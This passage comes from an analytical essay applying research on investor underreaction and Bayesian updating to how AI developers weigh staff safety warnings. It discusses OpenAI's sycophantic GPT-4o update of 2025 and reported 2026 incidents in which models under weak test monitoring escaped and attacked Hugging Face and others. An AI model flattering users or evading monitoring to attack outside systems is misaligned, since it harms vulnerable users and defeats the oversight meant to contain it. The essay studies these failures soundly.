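where x is the eventual outcome, F(t) is the average forecast of it at time t, and F(t−1) is the average forecast of the same outcome one period earlier. The left side is the forecast error and the term in brackets is the revision. The constant c should be zero if forecasters have no general tendency to aim high or low.

Suppose that a fixed share of forecasters, λ, fail to update in each period. The rest adopt the best forecast that the available information allows, E(t). The average forecast is then a mixture of the best forecast and the old average:

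F(t) = (1 − λ)E(t) + λF(t−1)

Rearranging gives the best forecast in terms of the two averages:

E(t) = [F(t) − λF(t−1)] / (1 − λ)

Subtracting F(t) from both sides shows how far the average still has to go:

E(t) − F(t) = [λ / (1 − λ)] × [F(t) − F(t−1)]

The outcome x differs from the best forecast only by later news, which nobody could have predicted at time t. So the forecast error is the remaining gap plus a term unrelated to the revision, and the regression coefficient is

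β = λ / (1 − λ), which means that λ = β / (1 + β)

If every forecaster updates, λ and β are both zero. If half of them fail to update, β is 1, and the average forecast still has to move as far as it just did.

Suppose forecasters expect a company to earn $1.00 a share in a future year. News then arrives that justifies a forecast of $1.64, but in each quarter, 75% of forecasters fail to update, so λ = 0.75.

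| Quarter | Average forecast | Revision | Gap still to close | Gap ÷ revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.16 | 16 cents | 48 cents | 3 |
| 2 | $1.28 | 12 cents | 36 cents | 3 |
| 3 | $1.37 | 9 cents | 27 cents | 3 |

If no other news arrives and the company earns exactly $1.64, the gap is also the forecast error. The error is three times the revision in every quarter, as the formula predicts, because 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The original gap of 64 cents shrinks by a quarter each time, so after n quarters a fraction 0.75ⁿ of it remains. The half-life, or the time it takes to close half the gap, is

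ln(0.5) / ln(0.75) ≈ 2.4 quarters

or about seven months. That would not be unusual for economic forecasts. In three surveys of forecasters, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008), in *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, estimated that errors after an economic shock had a half-life of between six months and a year.

A positive coefficient shows that the average forecast adjusts slowly, but it doesn't show why. The averages in the table would be the same if every forecaster updated each quarter but moved only 25% of the way towards the best forecast. Forecasters could sensibly do this if they had only imprecise information. According to *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko attribute the pattern to limited information rather than irrationality, while other economists have proposed different theories.

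### Errors in weighing evidence

Investors may see and understand all the news and still draw too weak a conclusion. In 1992 the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky distinguished the strength of evidence (how striking it is) from its weight (how reliable it is, for instance because it comes from a large sample). They found that people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight.

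For example, suppose a coin is known to be biased three to two, but nobody knows whether it favours heads or tails. One person sees four heads in five tosses and another sees ten heads in 17. The first result is more striking, at 80% heads against 59%, but the two are equally good evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how good evidence is. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Each head multiplies the ratio for "favours heads" by 1.5 and each tail divides it by 1.5. Both results have three more heads than tails, so both give a ratio of 1.5³, or about 3.4. If the two biases were equally likely to begin with, both people should now be 77% sure that the coin favours heads.

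In 1998, Nicholas Barberis, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied similar reasoning to share prices. One quarter's earnings are solid evidence but not very striking, so investors in their model treat a good quarter as temporary and underreact. After several good quarters in a row, they see a trend and overreact. The model can therefore explain both drift and reversal in the same market. However, as DellaVigna and Pollet point out, it doesn't explain why distraction would increase drift, so it can't account for the busy-day results by itself.

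The best recent evidence on how people weigh information comes from a card experiment in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021). The researchers told 500 people that a computer had picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades were in each deck, saw one card from the chosen deck, and estimated the probability that the deck was green.

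The researchers varied how informative the card was. If 90% of the green deck and 10% of the purple deck were diamonds, a diamond should make a person 90% sure that the deck was green. With 51% and 49%, a diamond should make almost no difference. Most earlier experiments had used fairly informative signals and no weak ones, and had concluded that people generally update too little.

Augenblick and colleagues found that people updated too little when the correct answer was above about 64%, and too much when it was below. They describe the pattern with

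perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

where S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. By this formula, a card that should make a person 90% sure makes the average person about 83% sure, and a card that justifies 55% produces about 56.5%. Participants treated the very weakest signals as if they were twice as strong as they were. In percentage points, though, underreaction to one strong signal is a much bigger error than overreaction to one weak signal.

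Their preferred explanation is that people are unsure how strong a signal is and therefore assume it is closer to average than it is. Participants who did worse on a test of careful reasoning overreacted more to weak signals and underreacted more to strong ones, and experience with the task reduced these errors. When participants could buy cards, they bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones. They also updated too little when they saw several cards at once, even when the cards agreed.

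Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern where people had money at stake. They used more than five million transactions from a sports-betting market and more than four million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, an American share index. Nobody knows how informative each piece of news in these markets was, so the researchers relied on a property of correct updating. On average, the squared changes in a person's probability should add up to the fall in uncertainty. The uncertainty of a probability p is p(1 − p). A probability that goes from 50% to 70% and back to 50% has moved without any fall in uncertainty. If this keeps happening, people are overreacting.

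Market probabilities moved too much long before an event was settled, when most daily news contains little information about the outcome. They moved too little or about the right amount in the last two weeks before an option expired. Option prices also reflect how much investors dislike risk, so they measure belief imperfectly, but the agreement with the card experiment is encouraging.

These results fit the drift in prices after earnings reports, which are strong evidence about a company's value. The results fit less well with the idea that soft information causes delay simply because it is soft. If vague remarks are weak evidence, we would expect people to overreact to them, as investors seem to have done with some promotional news. We would expect underreaction to words that are strong evidence, such as a frank answer from a manager who is usually right. Participants in the card experiment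 also knew exactly what was in each deck, whereas investors have no comparable information about a manager's choice of words.

### Doubt about the speaker

An investor may understand a manager's forecast but not believe it. Managers usually gain from a higher share price, so investors have good reason to discount their optimism until results confirm it.

In 2003, Amy Hutton, Gregory Miller and Douglas Skinner studied how investors respond to managers' forecasts of their companies' earnings. Investors responded to bad forecasts whatever else the managers said, but to good forecasts only when the managers also made specific predictions that others could later check, such as a figure for sales. General encouraging talk did not have the same effect. This is good evidence that investors take credibility into account, but it concerns their first response and doesn't show that prices drifted later.

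In fact, reasonable doubt should not produce drift on average. Suppose a manager announces a plan that will add $5 to the value of a share if it works, and investors think it has a 60% chance. The price rises by $3. If the plan works, the price later rises by another $2, and if it fails, the price falls back by $3. Over many such announcements, the average later movement is

(0.6 × $2) − (0.4 × $3) = $0

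Across all the plans, there is no delay, although the market would seem slow to respond to good news if we looked only at the successful ones. Prices drift upward on average only if investors are too sceptical. If 80% of such plans actually worked, for example, the price would later rise by an average of $1.

Wu and colleagues found that prices drifted after new content in managers' answers to analysts on earnings calls, and partly reversed after press releases at very small companies. This could mean that investors are too suspicious of what managers say under questioning and not suspicious enough of what they prepare in advance. But the same pattern could arise if investors took the answers seriously and needed longer to digest them. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could check whether drift is smaller for managers whose past statements have proved accurate. It should be smaller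 if investors doubt the answers, but a manager's record should make little difference if the problem is that the answers are long and complicated.

Rumours are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. Kargarzadeh and colleagues found that investors moved prices on the day of a rumour, even though many rumours are surely less credible than a chief executive speaking on the record.

### Relevance that nobody could have known

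All the explanations so far assume that investors could have known what the news meant. Banerjee and colleagues question this with a story about an alien who has to predict how tall a newborn baby will become. The alien can find out the parents' heights and the mother's age and diet, but doesn't yet know which of these matter. Years later, data on many grown children make it clear that only the parents' heights were useful. It would be unfair to say that the alien underreacted to them.

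In their model, a share's eventual value is

D = θs + ε

where s is the news, ε is everything else that affects the value, and θ is 1 if this type of news matters and 0 if it doesn't. Investors all see s but give only a probability p to θ being 1, so the price moves by ps. If the news does matter, the price later moves by a further (1 − p)s in the same direction. If it doesn't, the price goes back by ps. The average is zero, as it was with the manager's plan, and nobody could have made money from the pattern in advance. The difference is that investors here do not doubt the news itself. They don't know whether such news has anything to do with value, and they can't find out by reading more carefully.

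Drift then appears because of hindsight. Researchers tend to study signals that turned out to predict profits and look back at how prices responded to them. Signals that turned out to be useless get less attention, even though prices should have reversed after them.

If this explanation is right, drift should fade as investors learn which signals matter. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study of 97 patterns in share returns, which found that profits from trading on them fell by 58% after researchers published them. That fits the explanation, but it would also happen if trading and data became cheaper. Earnings drift has nearly disappeared in larger companies, which also fits, but the timing fits less well. Drift was still large in the 1980s, long after its discovery, and investors by then can hardly have doubted that earnings matter, even if they were unsure how well one quarter's surprise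 predicted the next.

The argument is stronger for words. In 2010 nobody had good evidence that passive wording or unscripted remarks about costs would predict returns, and some of the language models researchers now use to measure them did not exist. Meursault and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by training their model only on past calls, but they chose the method later, when they knew much more about analysing text than most investors did at the time of the calls.

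### When a large surprise deserves less weight

Investors may also be unsure how much a piece of news matters, even when they know whether it is good or bad. Graeber, Roth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huge if True* that the size of a surprise can help them judge this. If a company's earnings beat forecasts by 1% of its share price, investors will probably conclude that the company is worth somewhat more. If earnings beat forecasts by 100% of the share price, taking the figure at face value would imply an enormous jump in the company's value. Such jumps are rare, so the figure is more likely to be a poor guide to future profits, perhaps because it includes a one-off gain.

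In their model, the correct return is the surprise multiplied by an unknown positive number. Investors know roughly how large returns usually are, so a very large surprise is a sign that the multiplier is small. Leaving out the scale factors, the best response to a surprise s is proportional to

s / √(1 + s²)

A surprise of 1 gets about 71% of the maximum response, a surprise of 3 gets 95%, and a surprise of 10 gets more than 99%. Beyond a certain point, more extreme news hardly changes what a sensible investor should think. The model also predicts that investors who are less sure of the multiplier will respond less to large surprises but more to small ones. If distraction weakened every response, investors would respond less to small surprises too.

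Graeber and colleagues tested this on 896 American adults with share-trading accounts. Each participant read about five real companies that were about to report earnings, saw an invented figure for each, and predicted how the share price would move that day. Half of them also had to read some irrelevant company history and answer within 40 seconds. This pressure made their predictions about a quarter less sensitive to the figures across the full range of earnings surprises, but about a quarter more sensitive when the surprises were very small.

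They found a similar pattern in 224,350 real announcements from 1984 to 2023. When a company's accounts were a poor guide to its value, investors responded less to surprises overall but more to those close to the forecast. Investors also responded less to Friday announcements, but even when the surprise was small, which is closer to what inattention predicts. However, the researchers compared companies that announced on Fridays with others in the same industries, so Vedrashko's objection still applies.

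If investors were making mistakes about hard-to-value companies, prices should later have reversed after small surprises and drifted after large ones. Graeber and colleagues found drift in the sample as a whole but no sign that it depended on how hard a company was to value. They regard this as consistent with sensible updating. But the estimate is too imprecise to settle the question, because its margin of error includes a reversal as large as the original extra response to small surprises. *Coarse Categories in a Complex World* (Graeber, Roth and Sammon, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reported noisy signs of overreaction to small surprises and underreaction to large ones.

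## What do these explanations predict about safety concerns at an AI developer?

A manager who can't check a warning before a release can still estimate how much weight to give it. That weight depends on how often staff object to models with a serious flaw compared with models without one.

Take an invented example. Suppose 2% of a company's new models have a serious flaw. An engineer objects with probability 0.6 if the flaw exists and 0.1 if it doesn't, so an objection has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. To update, the manager turns the 2% into odds, multiplies by 6 for each independent objection, and turns the result back into a probability:

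Before any objection: 0.02 / 0.98 = 1/49

After one objection: 6/49, a probability of 6 / (6 + 49) ≈ 11%

After two independent objections: 36/49, a probability of 36 / (36 + 49) ≈ 42%

The first objection raises the probability of a flaw more than fivefold, even though nobody has verified anything. If a different engineer objected to 60% of models whether or not they had a flaw, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the manager could reasonably ignore the objection.

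The estimate rises to 42% only if the second engineer reached the same view independently. If the second objection only repeats the first, the estimate stays at 11%. If there is an even chance that the second engineer copied the first, the second objection has a probability of 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8 if the flaw exists and 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55 if it doesn't. Its likelihood ratio is then about 1.5, and the estimate rises only to 15%.

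The example also assumes that nobody else examined the model. If ten equally careful engineers examined it and only two objected, the chance of a flaw would fall to about 0.1%. We would expect six objections to a flawed model and one to a sound model, so two would be reassuring. But this reasoning holds only if the other eight would have objected had they found a problem, and staff may have reasons to keep quiet.

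### How likely must a flaw be to justify delay?

Doctors face a similar problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, describe a threshold model that connects evidence, which comes in degrees, to a choice between acting and not acting. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the formula:

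threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't.

In the AI example, suppose a delay would prevent all the harm from the flaw but cause losses a fifth as large. If the harm is 100, delay saves a net 80 when the flaw exists and loses 20 when it doesn't. Delay is therefore justified when the probability of the flaw exceeds 1 / (1 + 80/20) = 20%. That probability is 11% after one objection, which is too low to justify delay, and above 20% after two independent objections.

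At 42%, the company should delay even though the engineers are more likely to be wrong than right. Medicine has more extreme cases. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite an estimate that the benefit of treating suspected tuberculosis is about 36 times the harm, so by the formula, doctors should treat a patient with just a 3% chance of having it.

A company that waits for proof is using a much higher threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that a similar rule in medicine leaves patients without treatments that would probably help them but lack good evidence. Expert panels don't always follow the rule. In a study of 456 World Health Organization recommendations, about 55% of the strong ones relied on evidence of low or very low quality. Some of these may be sensible despite the weak evidence, if the possible benefits are large and the harms small.

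### Why a release date does not drift

Suppose the manager gives each objection half its proper weight in log-odds, which means taking the square root of its likelihood ratio. Two objections together then multiply the odds by √36 = 6 instead of 36.

| Independent objections | Correct estimate | Estimate at half weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 11% | 5% |
| 2 | 42% | 11% |
| 3 | 82% | 23% |

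After two objections, the manager's estimate is 11%, which is below the 20% threshold, so the company releases the model on schedule. A third objection would change the decision, but there may be no third engineer to raise one, or it may come after the release.

Investors who made the same mistake would still move the price. Suppose the flaw would take $100 off the value of a share, and the price already includes a $2 discount for the 2% chance that the flaw exists. Two objections should lower the price by a further $40 or so. If investors gave the objections half the weight they deserve, the price would fall by about $9 at once and, on average across many such cases, by another $31 as the truth came out. A researcher could measure both drops, but would find no similar change to measure at the company, because the release date stays the same.

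Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that a small change in belief usually produces a small change in action when people can choose any point on a scale. When they have only two options, each option is best for a wide range of beliefs, so a change within that range has no effect on what they do.

This can also stop people learning from one another. In the simplest model, people take turns adopting or rejecting something. Each has a private opinion and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. If the first two adopt, the third should adopt too, even if their own opinion is unfavourable, and so should everyone after them. If each private opinion is right 70% of the time, the model's formula implies that a long line of people will settle on the right choice only about 75% of the time. At a company where reviewers see earlier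 approvals but not the reasons for them, ten approvals may contain little more information than two.

Adding a compromise option doesn't necessarily help. In a version of the model where the penalty grows faster than the size of the error, the first person picks the middle option whatever their own opinion, so the next person learns nothing from that choice. Approving a release with extra monitoring could hide a reviewer's doubts in the same way.

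Giving each objection half its proper weight assumes more underweighting than the best experiment supports. The formula that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their card experiment implies about three-quarters of the proper weight. A manager who weighed the two objections separately would then reach 24% and delay, while one who treated them as a single, stronger piece of evidence would reach 17% and release the model. Participants underweighted several cards even more than one, so the manager's estimate might be lower still. But participants started from a probability of 50%, and nobody knows whether the formula holds for rare dangers.

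### Predictions that could fail

The predictions below are inferences by analogy from research on share prices. None of that research measured an AI developer.

| Explanation for slow prices | Prediction for an AI developer | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | Decision-makers respond more slowly near launches and when many issues compete | The same people respond just as quickly in busy weeks |
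| News that spreads gradually | They respond more slowly to concerns from other teams | Concerns from other teams change their estimates just as quickly |
| Too little weight on soft evidence | They act suddenly once a number or an outside event confirms a concern | They respond equally to words and numbers that are equally good evidence |
| Too little updating in general | Early concerns forecast later findings, even after allowing for decision-makers' own estimates | Flaws they thought 11% likely turn up about 11% of the time |
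| Too much doubt about the speaker | They respond less than the evidence warrants, but less so for staff whose earlier warnings proved right | An engineer's record makes no difference |
| Relevance that nobody could have known | They respond slowly to new kinds of concern and faster as cases accumulate | They respond to the tenth case as slowly as to the first |

#### Launches and competing issues

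The prediction about launches has some support from drug regulation, where officials also make safety decisions under time pressure. In 1992 the United States set review deadlines for its drug regulator, the FDA. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that decisions clustered just before the deadlines. Drugs the agency approved then had more safety problems later, including market withdrawals and severe warnings. Evidence from the agency's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the final discussions about labelling and managing risks.

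Informal deadlines seem to have a similar effect. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries. Drugs approved just before informal deadlines had more adverse effects, even among drugs for the same type of disease.

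The holiday pattern is persuasive because it is hard to see why riskier drugs would be ready for approval just before a country's own holidays. The evidence on formal deadlines is less secure because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, other researchers have questioned whether the original findings are robust. Both studies also measure the quality of approvals, while the prediction is about how quickly people respond to a warning.

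A developer may also respond slowly near a launch because it would lose more by delaying, not because its managers are inattentive. Customers may be waiting, or a competitor may be about to release its own model. If the loss from delay rises from a fifth of the harm to half of it, the threshold for delaying rises from 20% to 50%. A manager who weighed two independent objections correctly would put the risk at 42% and still release the model. An inattentive manager would also release it, but would still think the risk was about 2%. Only a record of what each manager believed at the time could distinguish the two.

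Hirshleifer and colleagues found that unrelated news distracts investors more than related news does. This suggests that a legal dispute or a server failure would slow an AI developer's response to a safety concern more than another safety concern would.

#### Evidence split between teams

Gradual spread of information could slow the response even if every manager reasons perfectly. Suppose one engineer raises an objection with a research manager, and another independently raises one with a product manager. Each manager correctly estimates an 11% chance of a flaw, and neither asks for a delay. If they pooled their evidence, they would estimate 42%, more than twice the threshold.

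Suppose two managers at an AI developer each have part of the evidence for a safety concern, and each objects. In a market, both could sell some shares, and the price would partly combine what they knew. At the company, their objections have no effect until somebody puts them together. This explanation therefore predicts the longest delays when the evidence is spread across teams, even if each part reached a manager promptly.

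#### Sudden action after confirmation

A company that does nothing for weeks after a warning, then withdraws a model within a day of a bad test result, may have responded correctly to both, even if it seems to have ignored the warning. Suppose 90% of flawed models and 2% of sound ones fail the test, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 45. If one objection had put the probability that the model is flawed at 11%, a failed test should raise it to about 85%.

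Comparing how a company responds to words and to numbers is fair only if both are equally strong evidence. Suppose a company delays after a failed test with a likelihood ratio of 6 but not after an engineer's objection with the same ratio. If the downsides of delay and all the other evidence are the same in both cases, the company is giving too little weight to words.

Sudden reversals also fit the model of people choosing in turn. Bikhchandani and colleagues predict that a modest piece of public news can overturn even a long run of approvals, because the run may depend on very little information. If so, an outside event might cause a reversal even when it adds little to what the engineers had already said.

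#### New kinds of concern

Banerjee and colleagues suggest ways to tell whether a delay comes from the effort of processing information or from not knowing which information is relevant. If effort is the problem, a tool that makes concerns easier to check should shorten the delay at once, and losing the tool should lengthen it again. If managers don't know which concerns matter, the delay should shrink gradually as they see how earlier cases turned out. It could grow again when the company builds a very different kind of model, since old experience may no longer apply.

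If an engineer could check a concern in two days and a missed flaw would cost millions, being too busy is a poor explanation for not checking, unless the concern was extremely unlikely to be right.

### Overreaction to weak warnings

The same research supports the opposite prediction, that companies will respond too strongly to warnings that are vivid but weak. A single disturbing conversation with a model may alarm managers more than a small rise in harmful answers across 50,000 conversations, although the rise may be much better evidence. Griffin and Tversky's work suggests that people make this mistake, and Kargarzadeh and colleagues reported overreaction to some news stories.

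One weak warning would rarely change a release decision. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 should raise a 2% risk estimate to 2.4%, and Augenblick and colleagues' formula implies that people would raise it to about 2.5%. But the errors can add up. Twelve such independent warnings should raise the estimate to 15%, which is below the 20% threshold. If managers overweighted each one as it arrived, their estimate would reach 27% and they would delay a release that they should have approved.

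Time pressure may also affect which warnings get too much weight. If managers resemble the rushed investors in Graeber and colleagues' experiment, those close to a launch might spend too long on minor faults and discount the most alarming claims because they seem implausible. The simple attention explanation predicts that they would respond less to every concern. A company could compare these predictions by recording how serious each concern would be if true.

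A delay that turns out to be unnecessary doesn't by itself show that a company overreacted. If a company correctly delays whenever the chance of a flaw is 42%, it will find no flaw 58% of the time. It would be overreacting if flaws turned up less often than its managers estimated, or if managers tended to reverse their first response without learning anything new.

Hindsight can also make correct estimates look like both errors. Suppose managers correctly give each of ten new kinds of concern a 10% chance of mattering. If one does matter, they will seem to have underreacted to it and overreacted to the other nine.

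### What a test would need

A test would need dated records of every concern raised during a period chosen in advance. Each record should show who raised the concern, when it reached the decision-makers, whether the person knew of earlier objections, and who else examined the model without objecting. Decision-makers would record their estimate of the risk before hearing the concern, soon afterwards, and at regular intervals until the outcome was clear. They would also record their threshold for acting, so researchers could distinguish a change of belief from a change in the downsides of delay.

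Researchers would then need to know whether each flaw was real. If the company delayed a release and changed the model, researchers should test the version people objected to, because the changed one may no longer have the flaw. They should also run the same tests on models nobody criticised, and allow for how widely each model is used. Cohen and colleagues note a similar problem with drugs, where popular ones attract more reports of side effects simply because more people take them.

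The records must include concerns that turned out to be wrong. Suppose managers give each of 100 concerns an 11% chance of being right, and 11 turn out to be right. Anyone who studied only those 11 would conclude that managers had greatly underestimated the danger every time, even though their estimates were accurate across all 100.

With complete records, researchers could begin by grouping concerns by the managers' estimates and counting how many proved right. If managers gave two independent objections half weight, as in the invented example, flaws they thought 11% likely would turn up 42% of the time. In 20 such cases, researchers would expect about two flaws if the estimates were accurate and about eight if managers had given the objections half weight. A few dozen cases might be enough to detect a large error, but a small one would take many more.

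A second test, borrowed from Coibion and Gorodnichenko, would check whether managers' estimates tend to keep moving in the same direction. It can mislead if later increases come from separate new evidence that happened to point the same way, so it also needs many cases.

Augenblick and colleagues' method, which checks whether squared changes in probability match the fall in uncertainty, would work even when nobody knows how strong each concern was. Suppose a company gives each of 100 models a 2% chance of a flaw, and tests then show that two are flawed and 98 are sound. The squared change is 0.98² = 0.9604 for each flawed model and 0.02² = 0.0004 for each sound one, so the average is

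[(2 × 0.9604) + (98 × 0.0004)] / 100 = 0.0196

The uncertainty started at 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 and is now zero, so the average squared change exactly equals the fall in uncertainty. If researchers had looked only at the two flawed models, the squared change would have been 49 times the fall in uncertainty, and the managers would have appeared to overreact. An average squared change well below the fall in uncertainty would suggest underreaction, if the managers' starting estimates were right.

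To find out how much an objection should count, a company could ask engineers to review some models with planted flaws and some without, and measure how often they object to each. The invented example assumed these rates were 60% and 10%. Engineers may behave differently in an exercise than before a real launch, and planted flaws may be easier to notice than natural ones. Asking managers for regular estimates might also make them pay more attention to concerns, which could shorten the delay during a study.

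## How have AI developers responded to concerns that staff could not prove?

No AI developer appears to have published dated records of its staff's concerns and its managers' estimates of the risk. The public evidence consists of companies' own accounts, journalists' reporting and letters from staff, and most of it concerns OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In the best-documented case, managers knew that some testers were uneasy about a model but acted on favourable numbers instead.

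### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) used interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to reconstruct how the company handled a GPT-4o update that staff called HH. The dates below combine their account with OpenAI's own published account.

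| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Chief executive Sam Altman gets emails from people who say ChatGPT understands them as no person ever has. He asks colleagues to look into it. |
| Late March | OpenAI releases an earlier update, called GG. |
| April, before launch | Users in a trial prefer HH to other versions. Some expert testers say it feels slightly off. |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases HH to everyone. |
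| 27 April | After two days of complaints, OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and changes the model's instructions to reduce the problem. |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring GG, which takes about 24 hours. |
| August | OpenAI releases GPT-5, a new default model that is less inclined to validate whatever users say. |

HH was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too much. Some of this was merely silly, as when it told a user who asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. But OpenAI found that HH also encouraged people's anger and impulsive decisions.

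OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good before the launch. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product by giving them to different groups of users, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back the next day, according to four employees. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It considered holding the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" but decided to launch because users had liked it. A week after the launch, it called this the wrong decision.

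The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy did not come up explicitly in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to validate users. They also report, citing three employees, that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal review.

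How harshly to judge the decision depends on which description managers heard. Anyone who knows what happened next will read "slightly off" as "sycophantic", but a manager who heard only "slightly off" had to consider every fault the testers might have sensed, most of which would have been harmless. Managers who heard "sycophantic" would have had less excuse, because OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

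The favourable numbers were poor evidence about sycophancy in particular. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model can do well in a user trial because it flatters them. In the earlier invented example, one objection raised the chance of a serious flaw from 2% to 11%. Suppose the flaw is sycophancy, and that 80% of sycophantic updates and 50% of other updates win their user trials. A win then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and should raise the estimate again, to 16%. A manager who assumed that flawed updates win only 25% of the time would use a ratio of 0.5 and lower the estimate to 6%. That assumption would be reasonable for most faults, since most faults annoy users.

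OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but nobody has said publicly how often the testers were uneasy about them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much weight the April warning deserved.

#### Was releasing it a mistake at the time?

OpenAI could also have argued that a release is easy to reverse. In the earlier example, a flaw would cause harm of 100 and a delay would cause a loss of 20, so delay made sense if the chance of a flaw was above 20%. If the company could withdraw a bad update quickly enough to limit the harm to 40, delay would save a net 20 when the flaw existed and lose 20 when it didn't. The threshold would then be 1 / (1 + 20/20) = 50%, and neither one vague objection nor two independent ones would justify waiting.

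This argument works only if the company notices the fault quickly and has a sound version to go back to. OpenAI noticed HH's problem within two days, but GG was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it. The rollback came days or perhaps a few weeks after the tester's remark, but a less sycophantic default model didn't arrive until August, about five months after the emails in March.

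Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases, and the reporting does not establish how many people would have had a crisis anyway. Still, the reporting suggests that sycophancy did more harm, and that the harm took longer to appear, than complaints about a soggy cereal cafe would indicate.

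Seven weeks before the launch, Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, complained that a company blog post treated safety concerns as alarmist unless people had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" (Fortune, 2025). Brundage had no part in the GPT-4o decision, but a company that followed the rule he described would have released HH.

The GPT-4o case also conflicts with the finding by Kargarzadeh and colleagues that investors overreact to stories and underreact to numbers, because OpenAI's managers gave too much weight to numbers and too little to a verbal judgement. However, most of the news stories that investors overreacted to were good news about products, and so was the A/B result. The managers and the investors may both have been too easily convinced by good news, whatever form it came in, but one release is too little evidence to tell.

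### Warnings before the attacks of 2026

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes a case with more serious consequences. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Months later, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models, and several other organisations.

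The emails have no published dates, so nobody outside the company can measure the delay exactly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had a second chance to act. Fortune (2026) reported that the company did not know about the attack for a week. OpenAI then stopped training new models for two weeks, increased its monitoring of AI agents and isolated its test systems more thoroughly.

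OpenAI didn't know about the attack for a week, which is good evidence that the two employees were right about the monitoring. Better monitoring would probably have helped OpenAI find out sooner, but the delay doesn't show that it would have prevented the attack.

The sourcing is stronger than usual for a story of this kind because the reporters saw the emails. But the claim that OpenAI took no extra precautions in response comes from the unnamed employees. A fuller account in Chinese, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), includes the company's reply. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He acknowledged that it needed to improve its safety practices faster, and said it had slowed some AI development to do so. His comments are general and do not dispute what the executives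 told the two employees.

Unlike the testers of GPT-4o, the two employees made a claim that managers could partly check. Somebody could presumably have found out in a day or two how closely the company monitored its tests, but nobody could check in advance whether a model would do anything harmful while no one was watching. The executives' reported answer was about the release date and addressed neither point, so they may have agreed that the monitoring was poor and decided to accept the risk.

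Security staff describe a similar pattern over a longer period. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five unnamed people who say that staff had been raising concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The staff told top leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily obtain the company's technical secrets. One concern was that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff thought that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

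OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. In August 2026, according to one of the sources, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure. If the staff's account is accurate, that was more than three and a half years after the first warnings.

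Some of that delay may have been reasonable. The main code store was so large and complicated that it may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it, so the danger staff warned about was smaller in 2022 than in 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in an executive conference room, and US prosecutors have charged an engineer with planting it. Former employees told reporters they were not surprised. But a hidden microphone is a different weakness from an open code store, and after any security failure it is easy to find an old warning that seems to have predicted it.

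Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, wrote in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that until then "we could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The letter and the reports of ignored warnings could both be accurate, because managers can let staff raise concerns without acting on them.

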